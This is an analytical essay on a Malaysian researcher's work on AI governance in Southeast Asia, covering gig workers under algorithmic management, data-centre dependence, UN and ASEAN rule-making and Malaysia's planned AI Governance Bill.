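
Tan has better evidence about platform work, where the dominant companies are mostly from the region. *The Plight of Platform Workers Under Algorithmic Management in Southeast Asia* (Tan and Gong, 2024) reviews published research on app-based drivers and delivery workers. Grab began in Malaysia as the taxi app MyTeksi and later took over Uber's business in Southeast Asia. Its main ride-hailing rival, GoTo, is Indonesian. In a 2021 survey, 94% of respondents in Malaysia and 52% in Indonesia named Grab as their preferred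 ride-hailing app.

These companies use algorithmic management, in which software assigns work, sets prices and monitors performance. While the platforms were competing for drivers, they subsidised fares and pay. Once they had more drivers than they needed and came under pressure to make profits, they raised commissions and cut incentives. Drivers learned of the changes through their phones. One Malaysian driver litigated for more than two and a half years to get her account reinstated.

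Tan and Gong acknowledge that business decisions and algorithms are hard to separate here. A company can cut pay without any AI. They concentrate on what this kind of management does to relationships:

- Drivers become isolated. They have only brief contact with customers, no manager to talk to and no shared workplace.
- The platform drops an employer's obligations. It calls drivers "partners", so rules on minimum wages, paid leave and notice of dismissal do not apply.
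- Power becomes more concentrated. The platform knows far more about the market than any driver, and workers have few ways to challenge an automated decision.

Here Tan applies her relational ethics to a real industry, and she is more precise than in her earlier discussion of ubuntu. Correcting every biased decision in such a system could still leave the drivers isolated and without an employer.

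It is less certain that platform work left drivers worse off than before, because much work in Southeast Asia was already informal and many drivers had no employment rights to lose. Researchers in Indonesia found that Gojek unintentionally helped motorcycle taxi drivers to organise, because it gave them a "pseudo-employer" to bargain with. In early 2020, Greater Jakarta had an estimated 5,000 or more driver communities, which helped members after accidents and raised money for them. Some drivers also prefer flexible work to formal employment.

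The case supports what Tan's interviewees said about local firms, though the distinction between local and foreign firms is not always clear. Gong and Tan had noted that many of the region's most valuable start-ups receive capital from the investment arms of American and Chinese technology companies. The platform paper recommends learning from the European Union's stricter rules for the largest platforms and, beyond the West, from China's 2022 regulations, after which delivery companies registered their algorithms and reported giving riders more time.

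Malaysia has since passed its own law, the Gig Workers Act 2025. According to *Plugging gaps in pursuit of decent work* (2026), published by the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia, the Act requires basic transparency in contracts and timely payment, offers ways to resolve disputes, and makes platforms ensure that workers contribute to social security. It thus restores some of the lost obligations but does less about unequal information. An earlier ISIS Malaysia assessment noted that the Act requires human review of certain automated decisions but sets up no comprehensive system of transparency and accountability for algorithmic control.

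### The risk of being left behind

By the mid-2020s Tan was also writing about the harm a country may suffer by using too little AI. *AI Governance in Malaysia* (Tan, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a KRI report, collects the views of people involved in Malaysian AI policy. KRI conducted more than 20 interviews and held a roundtable in August 2024 with officials, companies, academics, civil society organisations and independent experts, according to the national news agency Bernama.

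The Edge Malaysia's *Clarity on AI's impact crucial for governance framework* (2025) quotes the report at length on three categories of risk:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Being left behind | Missing AI's benefits for health, science and productivity; losing markets to competitors that adopt it |
| Unsafe AI and unintended consequences | Technical failures, poor design and bias; wider effects on jobs, inequality and the environment |
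| Malicious use | Cyberattacks, fraud, autonomous weapons, disinformation and deepfakes |

The four researchers also distinguish these risks from a lack of readiness, such as weak institutions or low public awareness. A shortage of trained regulators makes an unsafe system more likely to cause harm, but it is not a danger of AI itself.

The first risk is hard to reconcile with Tan's earlier complaint that the ethics debate left out the option of "not building". If slow adoption is a harm, refusing a system and regulating it both have drawbacks. Tan and Nik Sharifulden (2025) accept this in *Finding the Right Balance*, warning that too much regulation may leave the country behind. They recommend a softer approach for now and possibly tighter laws later.

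The two positions are compatible if refusal applies to particular uses. Malaysia could reject facial recognition for mass surveillance and still want AI that reads medical scans. This also fits Tan's view of AI as a means to goals a society has already chosen. However, the category of "being left behind" does not identify which systems are worth adopting, so a government could use it to justify almost any purchase.

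The choice of participants may also have influenced the result. Tan (2024) reports in *Navigating Malaysia's AI Future* that 25 of the 31 people who answered a poll at the roundtable preferred standards to laws, but cautions that the sample was not representative. Bernama does not list platform workers or other affected groups separately among the participants, although civil society organisations may have spoken for them. The roundtable was still mostly a meeting of experts by the standard Tan applies to international guidelines.

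Adopting AI may not protect a developing country from economic losses, either. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) point out that many poorer economies compete through cheap labour. If companies in rich countries automate their call centres and IT support, they may stop sending that work abroad, so a Malaysian or Filipino firm could lose its foreign customers even if it uses AI well.

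### Do local data centres and downloadable models help?

One response to dependence is to host the infrastructure domestically. Chai (2026), in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, counts more than $34 billion of investment in Malaysian data centres, from nearly every major American and Chinese cloud company. Much of it went to Johor, the state next to Singapore. Vichyanond (2026), in *Data Center Boom in Malaysia*, attributes the boom partly to Singapore's ban on new large data centres from 2019 to 2022 and to Malaysia's appeal as neutral ground as American and Chinese technology separate. Tan described this short-term advantage in 2022.

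Hosting a data centre in Johor does not necessarily give Malaysians control over what happens inside it. ISIS Malaysia's *Owning the future* (2025) describes the country's continued heavy reliance on foreign engineering and imported hardware. Another ISIS Malaysia paper argues that foreign-owned AI centres, which use large amounts of energy and water, conflict with Malaysia's environmental goals and plans for domestic digital development. According to 9DASHLINE's *Malaysia's gamble*, many of the data-centre commitments are for running finished models rather than training new ones.

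Even when a model is trained locally, it may belong to someone else. CSIS recounts a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which found that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centres and used American chips there to build Chinese models. The United States restricts exports of these chips, and it then considered tighter limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. It could therefore still decide which chips went into Malaysia's data centres.

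The government has tried to keep both suppliers, but this is difficult in practice. In The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia adopts neutral approach to AI chip access for data centres* (2025), the trade minister promised access to chips from both countries. According to Loo's *Unpacking Sovereign AI*, a deputy minister announced in May 2025 a "sovereign" national AI system that would run on Huawei chips. The government backed away from the project after controversy over the choice.

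Some developers release downloadable models by publishing the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that others can run it on their own machines. A hospital in Penang could use one without sending patients' records abroad, and the developer could not switch it off or raise its price. That would interrupt the flow of data Tan describes, whereas a foreign-owned data centre in Malaysia might not. But the hospital still needs chips, and if it rents them from an American or Chinese cloud company, it still depends partly on a foreign supplier. The developer also chooses the original training data and decides whether to publish the next version.

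Abungu and colleagues doubt that retraining a model on local data would do much to change the values it got from its original developers. They probably overstate the difficulty, since people can retrain a published model to answer requests it used to refuse. Still, changing what a model will answer is easier than giving it good knowledge of a language or culture that barely appeared in its training data.

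Countries could share the cost of training instead. In *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, Lam (2026) points to Latam-GPT, a language model that 60 institutions in 15 Latin American countries are developing together, and thinks Malaysia's investments could support something similar. A shared model would reduce reliance on foreign developers but not on foreign chipmakers.

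### Can developing countries leave advanced AI to others?

Countries with few regulators have to decide which dangers to work on first. *What AI Risks Concern Malaysia?* (Gong and Khoo 2025) advises improving governance "here and now, without speculating about uncertain risks such as AI superintelligence". Tan did not co-write this commentary, but it summarises the KRI report she wrote with Gong, Khoo and Nik Sharifulden. She had described the dispute over such risks more neutrally in *Visualising Societal Harms of Artificial Intelligence* (Tan 2023). Some experts warned of existential risks and wanted a pause in development, while others called this hype that distracted from the harms of existing systems. Tan thought the two sides had different ideas of what AI and its problems are.

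Gong and Khoo's advice makes practical sense because Malaysia cannot control how an American laboratory trains its models, but it can improve its own data protection and teach people about fraud. Their advice also fits Tan's complaint that others set the agenda for poorer countries.

Abungu and colleagues, several of whom work with the ILINA Program, which researches AI safety, start from much the same dependence but reach the opposite conclusion. By "highly capable AI" they mean systems that can do economically valuable tasks at least as well as people. Besides the loss of work, they expect such systems to make armed conflict more destructive, help authoritarian governments stay in power, manipulate users and strengthen the dominance of Western cultures. They are also concerned about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, which could kill a great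 many people.

They argue that existing conditions in the Global South, such as recurring wars and weak courts, would make several of these dangers worse there. National rules would offer limited protection, since people can reach online AI systems through virtual private networks and the data centres may be in another country. They therefore want governments to try to influence highly capable AI while companies are still developing it.

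One of their weaker arguments is that people in poorer countries would be easier to manipulate. They infer this partly from research on misinformation and from lower levels of education, which is not evidence about advanced AI. The risk from misalignment does not depend on how poorer and richer countries compare. A system that escaped human control would threaten Malaysians whether or not Malaysia had adopted it, and under Tan's principle the people affected should have a say in how much of that risk is acceptable.

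Other Malaysians have taken the possibility of an AI takeover seriously. ISIS Malaysia's *AI Governance white paper* (2024) cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that humanity may face an attempted takeover within five to 20 years, and discusses it alongside the danger of being left behind.

The risk of cyberattacks doesn't clearly belong to either side of this dispute. The KRI report, as quoted by The Edge Malaysia, warns that AI can make attacks on critical infrastructure cheaper and easier to carry out at scale. Abungu and colleagues describe how AI could find weaknesses automatically, operate many systems at once and hide who is responsible, and they expect highly capable systems to make these dangers much worse. Downloadable models can let a hospital keep its records at home, but they could also help people steal those records.

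This partly supports Gong and Khoo. Their commentary also lists cyberattacks as a malicious use of AI, and better preparation against them is useful whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

A government that prepared only for the attacks it had already seen would have less time to protect its hospitals and power companies once criminals obtained more capable systems. A country can be exposed to the most capable systems without building or buying them, though none of this proves that an AI takeover is likely. Abungu and colleagues recommend that governments appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically. Malaysia could do that while its regulators continue to work on data protection and drivers' contracts.

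## Who does Tan think should make the rules, and has this begun to happen?

Tan wants cities, industries, countries, regions and the United Nations to share the work of making rules for AI, rather than leaving it to any single body. Each would debate the issues it is best placed to handle, and laws and public institutions would back up its decisions. She made her boldest proposals when writing about the whole world and became more cautious when she began advising Malaysia.

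### Who would decide what

Tan begins the 2020 essay by asking governments to state a goal before considering whether AI is the best way to reach it. The goal should come from something people have already debated, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which have a 2030 deadline and indicators for measuring progress, or Malaysia's national plans for education and biodiversity.

Tan also thinks governments should check that AI works and be free to reject it if they find it unsuitable. Tan cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who found that AI had become highly accurate at tasks such as recognising speech. But he called systems that predict social outcomes, such as whether someone will reoffend or do well in a job, "fundamentally dubious", because studies showed that they did little better than manual scoring based on a few facts.

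In her essay, Tan also calls for governance that goes beyond self-regulation and gives examples of who could handle what. Countries would discuss cross-border data flows. Each national government would set data rules and hard limits on malicious uses, while sectors such as health and finance would handle privacy in their fields. Civil society would take part at national and city level. The Jakarta Post's *Rules for AI use needed in Southeast Asia's smart cities* (2022), an opinion article from EngageMedia, later applied her work to urban planning.

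Tan borrows an account of how such debates can lead to law. A group agrees on norms, the norms become law, and further reflection eventually gives them constitutional weight. Her examples of norms that began outside governments and large companies include the CARE Principles, which an Indigenous alliance wrote for data about Indigenous peoples.

Her 2021 report for EngageMedia is about how civil society in Southeast Asia could help make the rules. According to EngageMedia's summary of a podcast about the report, she advised organisations to join larger national and regional groups to approach policymakers together. She also wanted them to collect people's experiences of AI, because policymakers need evidence from the region.

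The most ambitious proposals are in the submission that Gong and Tan made in 2023 to the consultation on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. They asked for protection against harms to society as well as to individuals. One example is a social media algorithm that promotes divisive posts because they hold people's attention. They also asked for:

- participation that gives underrepresented communities a share of the resources, the agenda and the decisions
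- an independent fund, paid for by stronger states and large technology companies, to help such communities take part in global AI governance
- a binding global framework, so that protection does not depend on where a user lives
- impact assessments, both during development and wherever an organisation puts AI to use.

At KRI, Tan recommended a central national agency to coordinate AI policy and inform the public. Participants at the institute's 2024 roundtable broadly supported the idea but disagreed over whether the agency should oversee regulation. In a second poll there, 23 of 30 respondents preferred separate rules for each sector over one general law.

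Tan and Nik Sharifulden reported that stakeholders wanted any general law Malaysia passed to be modular. A short framework act would sit alongside standards and sectoral rules, which officials could update without returning to parliament. This would help the law keep up with the technology, but it would also move decisions away from elected representatives. Tan and Nik Sharifulden do not discuss this drawback.

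### An illustration: scoring welfare claims

In an invented case, a welfare ministry handles 100,000 claims a year and believes that 2% are fraudulent. A foreign company offers to score every claim for risk. Its system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

A ministry with a checklist of principles would ask whether the company can explain the scores, protects the data, has tested for bias and has named someone responsible. The company could satisfy every item, and the system would still flag 4,900 honest claims along with 1,800 fraudulent ones, so nearly three quarters of the flagged claimants would have done nothing wrong. If the system made errors at the same rate for every ethnic group, it would also pass a common fairness test. The checklist might also require human oversight, but that would help only if staff had time to examine all 6,700 cases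 properly.

Under Tan's proposals, the ministry would start by asking what the welfare programme is for. If the purpose is to reduce poverty, officials might find that more families fail to claim money they are owed than cheat, and spend the budget on reaching those who miss out. If fraud is the main problem, they would compare the system with a simple manual score, and could still decide to buy nothing.

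An impact assessment would then track what happens after the system flags a claim. It would include the effect on relatives who depend on the payment, which relational ethics would count as part of the harm. Claimants and caseworkers would help decide whether to buy the system and when to switch it off, instead of commenting on a finished contract. Data rules would limit which tax and health records the ministry could feed into the system.

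The national AI agency could also tell the ministry what other departments had learned from similar purchases. Mandatory reporting would reveal serious errors, and a regional network could pass on the experience of a neighbouring country that had bought the same product. Binding global rules would forbid the company to sell a version with weaker protections than it offers at home.

All this would take longer and cost more than a checklist. It would be excessive for software that sorts the ministry's email, so governments would need a way to reserve the full process for systems that can seriously harm people. Tan and Nik Sharifulden partly accept this, since they mention safeguards specifically for high-risk uses.

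### What the United Nations adopted

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Its AI section, which ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces, covers several of the same subjects as the submission but commits governments to much less. The consultation was open to everyone, so the overlap does not show that Gong and Tan influenced the text.

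| Gong and Tan's proposal | Closest provision in the Compact |
|---|---|
| Binding global framework | Cooperation between different national approaches; each country applies the Compact in line with its own policies and laws |
| Independent fund for participation in governance | A request for voluntary ways to finance AI skills and resources |
| Participation with power over the agenda and decisions | A scientific panel with balanced geographic representation, and a Global Dialogue for governments and others |
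| Protection against societal harms | Support for AI that preserves linguistic and cultural diversity |
| Impact assessments by developers and users | Assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities by the scientific panel |

In other parts, the Compact comes somewhat closer to their last proposal. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, it commits to human rights due diligence, meaning checks for possible violations, and to ways of providing a remedy. In *UN*, the free expression organisation ARTICLE 19 welcomed the references to due diligence but thought the wording on accountability, especially for large technology companies, could have been stronger. The Compact also covers only the non-military domain.

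In 2025 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, presented options for voluntary financing to the General Assembly. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that he was still calling for a global fund in February 2026, to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power. Gong and Tan wanted their fund to pay for people to take part in making rules, whereas Guterres's fund could give a country more computing power without giving it more say over the standards for using it.

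Governments will formally review the Compact during the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance promised in the Compact met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. A second meeting is due in New York in May 2027.

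This is a much wider group than the one that wrote the early ethics guidelines. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society submitted more than any other type of participant. They praise the consultation but point out that the Dialogue has no legal authority to turn its discussions into enforceable commitments. The United States, where many of the most powerful AI companies are based, was absent.

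Aneja and Gupta also raise an objection close to Tan's first principle. They think the Dialogue treated access to AI as desirable in itself and left little room to ask whether the technology helps development at all. The co-chairs' conclusions partly answer this. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs said that countries must weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity, not just gain access.

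Wider attendance did not settle who defines safety. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) reports a Pakistani delegate's observation that a small group of countries and companies was writing safety standards. Tan had said much the same of ethics guidelines six years earlier. Orembo, who works for the think tank Research ICT Africa, accepts that dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models deserve serious attention. But she argues that the safety debate overlooks what happens when weak institutions use ordinary systems, such as automated welfare that gives people no way to appeal, where a model could do harm even if it had passed every laboratory test.

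Some governments want the UN to go further. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Singapore's foreign minister called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution. This proposal would come closer to what Gong and Tan asked for than anything in the Compact if governments agreed to make the rules binding.

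### Malaysia's AI office and planned law

Malaysia now has the central agency that Tan recommended, the National AI Office. The cabinet had already approved it when she published her 2024 article, so her advice was more about what the office should do than whether to create it. According to The Sun, the office has set up seven working groups since January 2025, with 170 experts from various sectors.

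The office published a consultation paper on an AI Governance Bill on 10 July 2026. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) describes a design much like the one in KRI's work. A central authority would work with existing sectoral institutions, a set of principles would provide a national baseline, and obligations would depend on how risky a system is. This would put ethical principles into law, but their effect would depend on the duties and penalties attached to them.

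The planned law would also apply to foreign suppliers. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) says it would cover AI provided remotely or as a service, and W.Media's *Malaysia to enact AI law* (2026) says it would apply to systems used in Malaysia wherever the hardware is. A company could not avoid the law by scoring Malaysian welfare claims on a server abroad, though regulators might still struggle to inspect the system or collect a fine.

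None of this is in force yet. The Star's *Gobind* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expected to present the Bill to parliament early in 2027, with stricter testing, safety controls and human oversight for high-risk systems. On 24 November he told parliament that the Bill would include a mechanism for reporting AI incidents, to help the government identify new risks and improve safeguards. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) adds that an AI safety institute was still being developed.

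Incident reporting matches what Tan and Nik Sharifulden recommended in March 2025. The timing matches less closely, because they advised a softer approach at first and the government is preparing to legislate less than two years later.

### Can binding rules work in ASEAN?

ASEAN has so far relied on voluntary guidance. In *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, Fong (2026) reports that ASEAN followed its 2024 guide with a supplement on generative AI a year later. Wang writes in *ASEAN's Approach to AI Governance* that European Union representatives toured the region in early 2023 to promote their own rules. Officials in several countries thought the EU was moving too fast. ASEAN cannot pass laws, so a binding regional rule would need its members' agreement.

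ASEAN members do not all want the same thing, however. In January 2024 the speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives promised to propose a legal framework when his country chaired ASEAN in 2026. The Philippines has a large outsourcing industry, and Wang cites an estimate that generative AI could replace about 1.6 million of its workers. In October 2026 President Ferdinand Marcos Jr said that a digital pact would guide the region on AI, according to CNA's *Landmark ASEAN digital pact will guide region on AI, digital economy* (2026).

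Singapore, the next ASEAN chair, has different priorities. It plans to help smaller firms adopt AI and make it easier to move data across borders, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). It will also try to align the region's approaches to governance, according to *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026). Countries outside the region are still offering their own models. In November, *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (The Queenslander, 2026) reported that Australia planned to promote its AI safety standards in Southeast Asia.

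Tan's own regional proposal fits ASEAN's habits fairly well because it doesn't require a binding regional law. In June 2025, Tan and Bryan Yeoh, who works at a Malaysian centre for technology policy, published *Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia*. They supported the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia was promoting as that year's ASEAN chair. The network would support safety research, help make national rules compatible and give the region a common voice in global debates. Yeoh and Tan also wanted countries to cooperate on training, monitoring incidents and sharing data.

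Yeoh and Tan argue for cooperation mainly because harm crosses borders. Criminals in Myanmar and Cambodia run "scam farms", compounds where trafficked people are forced to carry out online fraud, and have begun to automate the work with AI. Yeoh and Tan put global losses at $18–37 billion in 2023, and the number of trafficked workers there at more than 200,000. A network could warn other countries about new methods, but criminals will not follow voluntary standards, so police and courts would still have to act.

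The network was still a plan when Yeoh and Tan wrote, so their article cannot show whether it now does any of this work. The network's value will depend on whether members staff it and report incidents honestly, including embarrassing ones in their own governments.

Tan therefore has a partial answer to the conflict between binding rules and ASEAN's approach. Countries can begin with standards and cooperation, then pass laws as they become better prepared. She and Gong want the binding framework to be global. But she does not explain how to persuade the United States or China to accept one, and she and Gong concede that enforcement is unresolved.

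### Who pays for participation?

Taking part in AI governance takes time and money, which a drivers' association or a group of welfare claimants may not have. The fund Gong and Tan propose is meant to address this in international governance, so it would not obviously help claimants influence a purchase by their own ministry. In her essay, Tan also makes AI experts responsible for explaining their systems in accessible terms. She cites a report by Upturn and Omidyar Network, which found that information about a system's existence, purpose and impact can matter at least as much as its source code. Claimants can describe a system's impact, such as a rejected application that left a family without food, without reading its code.

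Gong and Tan also suggest recognising token participation by checking who controls the resources, the agenda and the decisions. Malaysia's recent consultation does poorly on this test. The public had three weeks to comment on the paper, from 10 to 31 July 2026, and the government had already chosen the main features of the Bill. Earlier opportunities included a discussion in August 2025 between an official from the National AI Office and civil society groups (EngageMedia, 2025). People can raise concerns at such a meeting, but officials remain free to ignore them.

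ASEAN's guide raises a similar concern. According to Wang, officials reportedly sent a draft to American companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, for feedback. Companies that would have to apply the guide have useful knowledge, but also an interest in keeping the guide voluntary.

Even with enough money, someone has to choose who speaks for the affected people. Claimants may disagree with taxpayers about how strict fraud checks should be, and with each other about how much privacy to give up for faster payments. Tan does not say how to choose representatives or settle such disagreements. She and Gong also do not explain how a fund would stay independent of the states and companies that pay for it.

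Broad participation slows decisions down, which is a problem when AI is changing quickly. Guterres told the Dialogue that AI was moving faster than the world's institutions could respond, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. The modular law that Tan and Nik Sharifulden describe would speed decisions up by leaving more of them to officials. One compromise would be to let officials issue urgent rules that expire unless a wider group approves them, but Tan has not proposed this.

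### Local values and official secrecy

Tan wants countries in the Global South to govern AI through their own laws and cultural philosophies. A government could use the same argument to reject outside criticism of its surveillance or censorship.

The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026) quotes Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, as saying that the planned law would give special attention to citizens' rights and moral considerations, and that this might differ from a more technical Western approach. His words resemble Tan's criticism of ethics guidelines. However, the consultation paper exempts national security, where AI can seriously harm rights and outsiders find it hardest to see what a government is doing.

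In Singapore, public pressure changed the rules on contact-tracing data. The government collected the data to control Covid-19, then admitted in early 2021 that police could also use them in criminal investigations. When people found out, the backlash led the government to limit police use of the data to investigations of serious crimes. EngageMedia mentions the case alongside its podcast with Tan as an example of the tension between privacy and security.

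Tan proposes some safeguards against this. In her essay, she asks governments to put human rights before the needs of industry. She and Gong also want global standards for personal data that states collect, including tax and health records, and protection for users in every country. These positions rule out a defence based purely on local values, but Tan does not identify who could overrule a government that used one. If a ministry classified its fraud-scoring system on national security grounds, claimants might never learn that it existed, and Tan does not say who outside the government should be able to inspect it.
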